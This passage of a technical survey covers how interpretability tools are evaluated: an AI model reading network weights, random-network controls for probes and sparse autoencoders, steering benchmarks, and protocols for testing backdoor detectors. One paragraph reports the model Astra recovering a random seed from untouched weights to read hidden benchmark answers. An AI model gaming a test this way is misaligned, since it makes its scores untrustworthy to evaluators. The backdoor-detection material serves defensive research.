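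Astra could use Python and make a total of 50 network runs per problem, but could not train anything. It solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems, or 83%. The table covers the three kinds of problem in which Astra had to answer a question about a network rather than produce a new or changed one. It separates them by what determines the right answer: the weights alone, the weights plus a stated statistical model, or the network's behaviour on real data that Astra never saw.

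| Problem | Weights alone | Weights and statistical model | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a property | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 65 of 126 |
| Diagnose a fault | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | – |
| Check a claim | 15 of 15 | – | 32 of 57 |

Astra solved all 448 problems whose answers follow from the weights alone, including those that involve writing or editing. In one type of problem, a network contains six counters, and Astra had to determine how many steps each output takes to repeat, which no norm or quantile could give. The number can exceed ten trillion, but a single run shows only 1,024 steps. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods using the Chinese remainder theorem. It solved all 20 such problems without running a network.

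Astra also recovered information about training images from a normalisation layer, which stores the variance of each filter's output. Suppose one filter reads a first colour value, another reads a second, and a third reads their sum. If the stored variances are 1, 1 and 3.8, the covariance c of the two values follows from

1 + 1 + 2c = 3.8

so c is 0.9. Astra solved 96 equations of this kind and used the result to adapt a classifier to photographs with missing colour values, succeeding on 49 of 50 networks without seeing a photograph.

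Astra did much worse when it had to connect weights to the content of images. Asked to match the shuffled outputs of a dog and cat classifier to 12 breeds, with at most three names given, it solved only 2 of 12 problems. It relied only on the similarity of the outputs' weights, and swapping two similar breeds was enough to fail a problem. This resembles Claude's difficulty with the reordered CIFAR-10 labels, although Astra could use Python.

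Astra solved four of five problems in an earlier version of the breed-naming task. Some weights in the benchmark's early networks had never changed during training, so Astra could work backwards to the seed of the random number generator and sometimes read off hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani rebuilt the task and excluded the earlier solutions from the scores. Astra solved none of five problems in the rebuilt version.

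Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also wrote programs of two to about 40 lines that solve many instances in several groups of problems that Astra failed. Each program is specific to its task, so these results do not contradict the failure of the standard statistics. Astra can easily write programs of that length, which suggests that its main difficulty was choosing a method and checking the method's assumptions.

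Newer models are better at this. Astra solved 13 of 30 problems selected because it had done badly on them, while its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29 and Claude Fable 5.2 solved about three quarters. Of the 15 problems that depended on unseen photographs, Astra solved one and Astra 6.2 solved 14. The selection exaggerates the gap somewhat because it favours problems on which Astra was unlucky. All the models in this comparison could run code, and Astra 6.2 was not tested without tools.

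## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested on random networks

Some learned tools, such as probes, read a network's activations rather than its weights. Their outputs vary with the input, so they can't be compared directly with a weight statistic such as a layer's norm, which is the same for every input. Researchers can still use weight statistics to build a control, which is a network with the same architecture and weight statistics as the trained one but otherwise random weights. If a tool scores equally well on both networks, its score is not evidence that it found anything the trained network learned.

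The most obvious random network to use is the original before training, but training usually changes the size of the weights, which also affects the activations. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 independent inputs, each with variance 1. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 give an output with a standard deviation of about √1,000 × 0.02, or 0.63. If training raises the standard deviation of the weights to 0.05, random weights of that size give 1.58. A tool might do worse on the untrained network only because of this difference in scale.

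In a moment-matched network, each matrix's weights come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the corresponding trained matrix, so the norms are almost the same too. Shuffling the weights within each trained matrix would preserve more, including every quantile. Neither method preserves the singular values, because the few large ones in a trained matrix depend on how its weights are arranged.

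The weight-based comparisons used a simple statistic as a predictor and compared it with the tool. Here, the control is a random network with the same statistic as the trained one. If the tool scores equally on both networks, it can reach that score without learned structure, but this does not mean that a norm could replace the tool.

### Random labels for probes

Researchers were already testing probes on random networks when *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a complementary control that keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself. For example, if the activations identify each word, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the network does not represent parts of speech.

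Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn from the 45 in the dataset. If "dog" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. Grammar is no help, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

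The table gives results, in percent, for probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, but it can memorise most of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the network to ten hidden units makes it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

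Hewitt and Liang also tested a random network, which passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained layers. A linear probe identified parts of speech with nearly the same accuracy on this network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). But selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on word identity. Accuracy differed more on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. It was 79.9% for the random network, and 89.7% and 84.5% for ELMo's two layers.

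*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because its control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real one. Selectivity would therefore rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other tests. Activations that identify words clearly make any fixed list of tags easier to learn, so some of the control score is due to the network.

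*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure accounts for how hard the labels are to learn and does not require tuning the probe's size.

Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on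 Qwen 2.5 7B.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe needs examples labelled with the property it is to detect. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without labels. It relies on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds x from it:

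z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here f sets small values to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, and either penalises large values in z or limits how many can be nonzero. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, a typical autoencoder expands 2,304 activations into 73,728 entries, called latents, of which perhaps 160 are active at once. Each latent's column of W_dec gives its direction in the network's activations.

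Because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, researchers often score autoencoders by how easy their latents are to describe. A language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A language model then uses the description to predict which other words or passages activate the latent, and the accuracy of these predictions is the auto-interpretability score.

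### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on what a network has learned. They trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- a moment-matched model, with every matrix redrawn at the trained mean and variance
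- a moment-matched model that keeps the trained matrices linking tokens to activations
- the model before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

For the largest model, the trained version's auto-interpretability scores overlapped with those of all three random versions, while the version given noise scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. Autoencoder reconstruction metrics were also often similar for trained and random networks.

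The moment-matched models resembled the trained model more than the untrained one did, most clearly in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because moment matching preserves the norms of the weights. A comparison with only the untrained model would have made some of these measures look more sensitive to learning than they are.

A random network can give readable latents because language is sparse: any particular word is rare. If an input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sum of equally few directions. A random layer therefore keeps much of its input's structure, which an autoencoder can find. In toy experiments, random layers sometimes appeared to make their inputs even sparser.

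The latents themselves did differ. In the random versions of the largest model, one latent responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks". In the trained model, one responded to several words in phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens:

H = −Σ p·ln p

where p is each token's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

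The models given noise had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. These latents are hard to detect from the average auto-interpretability score, because it also includes the many latents that respond to a single word.

Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the descriptions were produced and scored. A tool can also pass this kind of control. In one case, language models answered questions about game-playing networks, and their accuracy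 fell to chance when the networks' weights were shuffled.

### Random directions inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

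The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.88 for auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90, and explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%. On a test of editing one fact about something without changing others, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

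This version is only partly random. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point is 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a new one at right angles to it, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned concept. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the decoder was completely fixed, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so learned directions evidently matter for both measures.

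They mattered much less for sparse probing, which selects the latents that best separate examples with and without a concept. With one latent, an autoencoder with a fixed random decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a concept by chance. Choosing 1,000 weights from millions to detect backdoors carries a similar risk.

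They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some used far more often than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions, even when they exist.

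### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

A random control shows whether a tool's score depends on learning, but judging whether the tool is useful requires comparing it with a simpler method on the same task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared probes trained on selected sparse autoencoder latents with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and boosted trees.

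Their main test measures whether the latents add anything to the methods a researcher already has. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test data. This resembles the added-value test for probes.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected latents to help more when data were scarce or one class was rare, but they found no meaningful improvement in those cases either. When training examples were mislabelled, or test examples differed from the training ones, they compared autoencoder probes with logistic regression alone, which did better on average.

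One failure came from a description that was too broad. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when the researchers translated the test examples into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so the description was correct only for English.

An earlier study had found that autoencoder probes could beat ordinary probes when they used every token in a passage rather than just the last. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this on 60 datasets. The share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they used every token and ordinary probes used only the last. The share fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also use every token, through a learned weighted average, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from giving ordinary probes less information.

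The latents did help the researchers notice problems in the data. One latent that separated human-written from AI-written text responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. The researchers could also find this shortcut by applying logistic regression to other text. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled examples, but the two were about equally accurate on the whole test set with corrected labels.

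### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in text and steer a language model to include it in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taken from existing descriptions of autoencoder latents. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, some with the concept and some without.

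The simplest method on activations, difference-in-means, uses a fixed formula:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The method detects the concept by taking the dot product of w and a new activation, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to the activations. The benchmark also includes a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and uses no activations.

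A language model gave each steered answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
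| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

Difference-in-means beats the autoencoder on both tasks, while prompting is far ahead on steering. On detection, bag-of-words reaches an AUROC of 0.914 without any information from the network, so a score above 0.9 need not reflect anything about how the model represents a concept.

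The two autoencoder rows show that much of the detection gap came from the choice of latent. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead of by its published description raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions, which often focus on single tokens rather than broader ideas, partly caused the poor results.

### Better latents for steering

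A latent that detects a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) therefore scores latents by their effect on the model's output and discards those with low scores. At layer 31 on AxBench, the remaining latents steered better than any other activation-based method. At layer 20, they reached 90.7% of the best such method's performance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the highest-ranked latents are not always the most effective, and that adding more of them does not consistently help.

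Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published descriptions with human labels by matching latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags users gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result but below prompting. Filtering latents by their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so better labels seem to account for most of the improvement.

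The match with LoRA is less certain. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used other concepts, and kept only the tags that fitted a latent best. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on the old descriptions, so the new concepts may be easier to steer towards, and LoRA might score higher on them too. However, the autoencoder nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept in its answers, which suggests that the new labels describe the latents' effects correctly. AxBench's low steering scores therefore probably reflect poor descriptions as well as the limits of autoencoders.

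*Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, argues that the negative results all concern concepts known in advance. Difference-in-means needs examples of a concept, so it cannot find one that nobody has thought of, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's outputs. Probing and steering benchmarks do not test whether a method can find such concepts. A moment-matched network could test this, because any concept that an autoencoder also finds in that network, such as a single word, does not depend on what the model learned.

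## How to compare a learned tool with a weight statistic fairly

Most published comparisons between weight statistics and learned tools leave some doubt about the result. The clean and backdoored networks may have trained for different lengths of time, the baseline may have been weak, or the test set may have been too small to separate two close scores. Seven steps would remove most of this doubt. Most of these steps already appear in published studies, but apparently no study includes all seven.

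| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Compare the tool with a ladder of baselines | Published one by one; the full ladder is a new proposal |
| Give both sides equal data and tuning, and fix each statistic's direction in advance | Published, except that fixing directions is a new proposal |
| Split the networks by training run | Published |
| Measure what the tool adds to the statistics | Published for probes; its use for weight-reading tools is a new proposal |
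| Match the groups on the statistic | New proposal, based on related published controls |
| Change the weights without changing the function | Published |
| Test on unseen conditions | Published |

### A ladder of baselines

Each baseline can rule out only some explanations of a tool's score. A series of them shows what kind of information the task requires.

| Baseline | What it means if the baseline matches the tool |
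|---|---|
| Training metadata, such as learning rate and number of steps | The task may need no information from the weights |
| Total norm | The overall size of the weights is enough |
| Quantiles of each layer | The distribution of values is enough, without their positions |
| Spectrum of each layer | Positions may matter, but a fixed formula captures what is needed |
| Linear classifier on sorted weights | A weighted sum of very fine quantiles is enough |

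The linear classifier comes last because it learns the most from the labels. For networks fine-tuned from one base model, it should also run on unsorted weights, which worked better than sorted ones in several of Huster and colleagues' tests.

Garg (2026) does something similar for probes in *How High Is 0.6?*, first measuring how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the target. When no single set is the obvious choice, Garg uses a series of sets, each containing the one before. The weight baselines can work the same way if each step keeps the earlier features and adds new ones. Garg also rechecks four well-known claims about what language models represent, such as geography and truth, against baselines computed from the input text. Some hold up, but the text baselines largely explain the results behind others.

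A simple rule written for the task can be an even stronger baseline. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. A script listed the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most, and GPT-6 Astra read the list and judged whether the model did anything its buyer had not asked for. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

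A short program that read the same page and looked for new words in web addresses had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for Astra. The difference was not statistically significant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates of correct verdicts on models that should be flagged and models that should not.

The study also included a baseline that runs the model on six example tasks, without the trigger, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Given this list instead, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. Of 48 backdoored adapters, it flagged 41 from the outputs and none from the weights. If an auditor can run the model, the ladder should include such a baseline.

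### Equal data and tuning

The learned tool and the weight statistic should get the same training networks, the same files and the same number of tuning attempts. The files matter because they can contain more than weights, such as the running averages stored by batch normalisation, which Shin and colleagues left out of their StatNN baseline. Claude once used such averages to work out that a network had trained for three steps, so a tool that reads them has information StatNN lacks.

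Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each probing method and chose among them using validation data. They warn that choosing by test score can make a method look better than it is. They did use average test scores to choose which sparse autoencoders to study, but this could only have helped the autoencoders, which still lost.

Thresholds should also be chosen before the test. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* chose each script's threshold using a separate development set. It also chose its criteria for success before the test set existed. Astra had to flag at least 75% of the backdoored models and at most 9 of the 320 clean ones. Nine false alarms would put the true false-positive rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

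The direction of a statistic is easy to overlook. A backdoor might raise a norm or lower it, and the total norm scored below 0.5 on three of the four attacks in Kabra and colleagues' test. Someone who reverses such scores after seeing them gives the statistic an unfair advantage. If a statistic is unrelated to backdoors, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀))

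for n₁ backdoored and n₀ clean networks. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, and always picking the better direction gives an average score of about 0.55. With 30 backdoored and 4 clean adapters, as in Lelle's main test, the average would be about 0.62. The training networks should therefore determine the direction. If none of them has a backdoor, the baseline can measure distance from normal values in either direction.

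### Splits by training run

Model zoos often include many snapshots of each network. A random split could put the snapshot from epoch 49 in the training set and the one from epoch 50 in the test set. The two have almost the same weights and accuracy, so a tool could score well by recognising which run a snapshot came from. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) suggests that this is a real risk. In its zoos of small networks, the weights moved smoothly during training, and the paths were distinct enough to tell the networks apart.

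*Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a study of data leakage in machine learning, calls the general problem similarity leakage. The remedy is to keep everything from one training run, including snapshots and reordered copies, on the same side of the split. Error estimates should also count runs rather than snapshots, because 100 runs with 50 snapshots each provide 100 independent cases, not 5,000.

Splitting by run does not help if the runs are too alike. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) criticises an existing ResNet-18 zoo because its networks differ only in their random seed, so predicting their properties means predicting the effects of seed noise. The paper introduces new zoos with varied hyperparameters.

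### Added value

We can apply the added-value test of Hewitt and colleagues to weights by giving one predictor the statistics s(W) and the other both s(W) and the tool's output. In the original version, the baseline predictor receives zeros in place of the representation, so both predictors have the same number of inputs.

For weight-reading tools, the test needs three separate sets of networks, one to train the tool, one to fit the two predictors, and one to score the predictors. If the tool and the predictors shared a training set, the tool's answers on that set would be more accurate than on new networks, and the combined predictor would rely too heavily on them.

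One detector can catch cases that another misses even when their scores are strongly correlated. In Lelle's main test, the norm statistic and a score based on the adapters' behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.74, but the norm statistic caught every backdoored adapter that the behavioural score missed.

How much a gain matters depends on how much room there was for improvement. The 56 layer statistics already predicted the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with an R² of 0.984. If adding a tool raised this to 0.992, the gain would be only 0.008, but it would remove half of the remaining error. Garg calls the range between what simple inputs can predict (the floor) and what the full input can predict (the ceiling) the headroom, and measures

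share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, transformers learned to combine the results of several studies. A probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a different kind of data because that data was less informative, not because the representation was worse. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe's share of the headroom went from 78% to 82%. The added value also roughly halved, so comparing it across datasets without dividing by the headroom would have been misleading.

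### Matched populations

An invented example shows how a confound can produce an impressive score. Suppose the norms of clean adapters have a mean of 10 and those of tampered adapters a mean of 11, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between a random tampered adapter and a random clean one then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5√2, or 0.71. The norm's AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

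AUROC = Φ(1 / (0.5√2)) = Φ(1.41) = 0.92

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A learned tool scores 0.93 on the same adapters and seems to work well.

The auditor then finds that the tampered adapters were trained for more steps, and trains new adapters with the same number of steps in both groups.

| Invented test set | Norm | Learned tool |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of steps | 0.92 | 0.93 |
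| Same number of steps | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Most of the tool's original score came from training length. The 0.10 above guessing is the only part that could reflect tampering.

Matching the groups on training steps removes the confound but keeps any effect that tampering has on the norm, such as the slight increase in Lelle's poisoned adapters. Matching them on the norm is stricter, because it tests whether the tool detects anything besides the norm. A tool could fail this test and still detect backdoors, but the norm would then detect them with less computation.

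Matching existing adapters by norm would discard many of them. In the example, the two distributions share about 32% of their area, so 50 adapters in each group would leave about 16 matched pairs. Training new adapters avoids this loss. The auditor could also rescale the weight differences to the same norm, as *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* did to prevent false alarms. But rescaling changes how a model behaves and could weaken the backdoor, so the auditor should check that the trigger still works.

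*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* compared backdoored and clean models with matched training. For each of 16 random seeds, both kinds learned from the same tasks, and only the answers to tasks with the trigger phrase differed. Other clean models learned answers containing the suspicious web address, but only for tasks that asked for it. Astra flagged at most 3 of 320 models in each version of this control. However, the suspicious word appeared in only 2 of 736 summaries of such models, so the control was a weaker test of Astra than of the script.

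### Changes that preserve the function

A tool that reads a network's function should give the same answer when the weights change but the function does not. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on implicit neural representations, using tools that had to recognise the image each network stores.

The first tests used 480 ReLU networks that each store one of six simple shapes and 1,000 that each store a handwritten digit. Cha and colleagues reordered the hidden units and rescaled each one by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16. Powers of two avoid rounding errors because computers store numbers in binary.

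The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes, and the percentage of answers that changed. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time for shapes and 10% for digits. The learned tool is designed so that the order of the hidden units does not affect its answers.

| Method | Shapes: before | After | Changed | Digits: before | After | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
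| 28 weight statistics | 96.7 | 24.2 | 75.0 | 33.0 | 11.5 | 89.0 |
| Statistics, normalised weights | 97.5 | 97.5 | 0 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
| Learned tool | 96.7 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 68.5 | 20.0 | 83.5 |
| Learned tool, also trained on altered copies | 100 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 38.0 |
| Learned tool, normalised weights | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 0 |
| Network's output at 81 points | 100 | 100 | 0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 0 |

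The statistics and the learned tool both failed when the units were rescaled. Normalising the units fixed this for both, with almost no loss of accuracy. Normalising divides each unit's incoming weights and bias by their norm and multiplies its outgoing weight by that norm, so all rescaled copies of a unit become identical.

Normalising also makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, because it removes the arbitrary scale of the units. After normalising, the statistics did about as well as the learned tool on shapes, with three more correct answers out of 120. On digits, the learned tool was right about twice as often, so its advantage there did not depend on that scale.

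Accuracy alone would not have shown all the changes in the learned tool's answers. When the tool had also trained on altered copies, its accuracy on digits fell by 10.5 points, but 76 of its 200 answers changed. Of these, 38 went from right to wrong, 17 from wrong to right, and 21 from one wrong answer to another.

Cha and colleagues then tested networks that store CIFAR-10 photographs and use a sine instead of a ReLU. Since a sine repeats, shifting a hidden unit's input by a whole period leaves its output unchanged. HiddenProbe, a learned tool they tested, runs the network on chosen inputs and reads its hidden values and outputs. Shifting each hidden unit by one period changed 61.6% of the tool's answers and lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 21.9%.

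Two repairs showed that HiddenProbe had been relying on shifts and signs that don't affect the function. Reducing every hidden value to a single period removed the effect of the shifts, and this version was 29.3% accurate. However, 19.1% of its answers still changed when the researchers reversed the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. When a version used only quantities unaffected by sign, none of its answers changed, and it was 28.7% accurate.

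The effect was smaller for tools trained with their published code on a much larger collection. In a test on 10,000 images, a one-period shift changed 7.3% of HiddenProbe's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 57.8% to 57.6%. A three-period shift changed 22.0% of answers and lowered accuracy to 54.4%. ProbeGen, which reads only the network's outputs, was 57.3% accurate, and none of its answers changed.

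An audit should report a tool's accuracy as well as its stability, since a tool that always gives the same answer would be stable. In one test, a learned tool received the normalised hidden values, outgoing weights and output bias of the digit networks, which together determine the output. It recognised 38.7% of the digits. When the researchers first combined the same numbers into the network's output, accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the tool had been given the necessary information but had not learned to use it.

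The auditor must also check that the altered network still computes the same function. Low-precision arithmetic can make a harmless shift visibly change the image, so Cha and colleagues computed the network's outputs at higher precision for the large test.

Language models complicate the audit because they can answer the same question differently each time. Cha and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol to name the shapes stored in 60 networks, three times with the original weights and three times with reordered and rescaled ones. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for Astra and from 86.7% to 79.4% for Sol. But the models also disagreed with themselves when the weights were identical. Astra's answers differed in 13.3% of pairs with identical weights and 15.7% of pairs across the two versions, and Sol's differed in 16.7% and 20.9%. A test of whether the distribution of answers had changed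 was inconclusive for both models.

Still, a drop of about 7 points is far smaller than the 72.5 points the ordinary statistics lost on shapes, so the language models probably relied much less on the scale of individual units.

The audit applies only to tools that are supposed to identify a network's function. It doesn't apply to a tool that estimates the learning rate, for example, because two networks with the same function may have been trained with different learning rates. A tool that fails the audit can still be accurate on unaltered networks, as the statistics were for shapes.

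### Unseen conditions

The auditor should hold out each attack, dataset or training method in turn, as Pitzalis and colleagues did with attacks, and score both the tool and the statistics on the one held out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose adapter statistics scored perfectly on familiar attacks, list stronger tests of this kind as future work.

*Customization under Fire* (2026) tested the learned detector PEFTGuard on poisoned adapters for image generators. In one configuration, it was 82% accurate when the poisoning targeted a familiar concept and 68% when it targeted a new one. It flagged every poisoned adapter in both cases, so all its errors were false alarms. If half the adapters were clean, it flagged 36% of the clean ones in the first case and 64% in the second.

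Weight statistics can also fail under new conditions. Cha and colleagues tested their tools on networks that stored the same CIFAR-10 photographs but started training from different initial weights. The accuracy of weight statistics fell from 23.8% to 12.9%, only slightly better than guessing, while HiddenProbe's stayed at about 30%. Testing only on networks with the same initial weights would have made the statistics look much more competitive than they were.

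The clean models also need to be trained under varied conditions. The false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The statistic's original false-positive rate did not reflect this problem because it was measured only on models trained with one recipe.

### How many networks a comparison needs

Kabra and colleagues tested their weight oracle on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks and report an overall AUROC of 0.81. In the Hanley–McNeil formula, Q₁ is then 0.681, Q₂ is 0.725 and A² is 0.656, so

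variance = [0.81 × 0.19 + 49 × (0.681 − 0.656) + 49 × (0.725 − 0.656)] / 2,500 = 0.0019

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.04, and the 95% range is roughly 0.72 to 0.90. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 235 networks in each group.

Comparing two methods on the same networks can be more precise than these figures suggest. Suppose a tool scores 0.81 and a statistic 0.75, with 50 networks in each group. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 0.065, larger than the gap. But both methods may do poorly on the same networks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.03, half the gap.

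To measure how much the gap between the two methods' scores depends on which networks were tested, the researcher can repeatedly draw random samples of the test networks, with replacement, and recalculate the gap each time. Each time a network is drawn, both methods' scores for it must be included. Cha and colleagues resampled images in this way, keeping all the altered copies of an image in the same draw.

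Matched tests need larger samples because they tend to bring scores closer to 0.5. In the invented example, the tool's score of 0.60 would be only 1.7 standard errors above chance with 50 adapters in each group, but 3.5 with 200.

### Overfitted baselines and useful explanations

One objection to the protocol is that the baselines can also overfit a benchmark. Suppose a researcher tries 19 independent statistics, none of them related to backdoors, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The best one, taken in its better direction, would typically have an AUROC of about 0.62 by chance. A longer ladder of baselines increases this risk. The researcher should therefore use validation networks to choose one baseline, and compare the tool with that one on the test set.

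Baselines can also be too specialised. The program that nearly matched Astra looked for new words in web addresses, and its developer used models with the same kind of backdoor as the main test to choose it from several scripts. It would probably miss a backdoor that affected something other than web addresses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is a better example of how to test a baseline, because its rule was fixed in writing before the test triggers existed.

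Another objection is that accuracy is not the only reason to use a tool. For all 40 backdoored models that Astra flagged, its first finding correctly described how the web address had changed. A norm cannot describe a change, and a buyer needs a description to judge whether the change was intended. When the instructions said that the new address was intended, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models.

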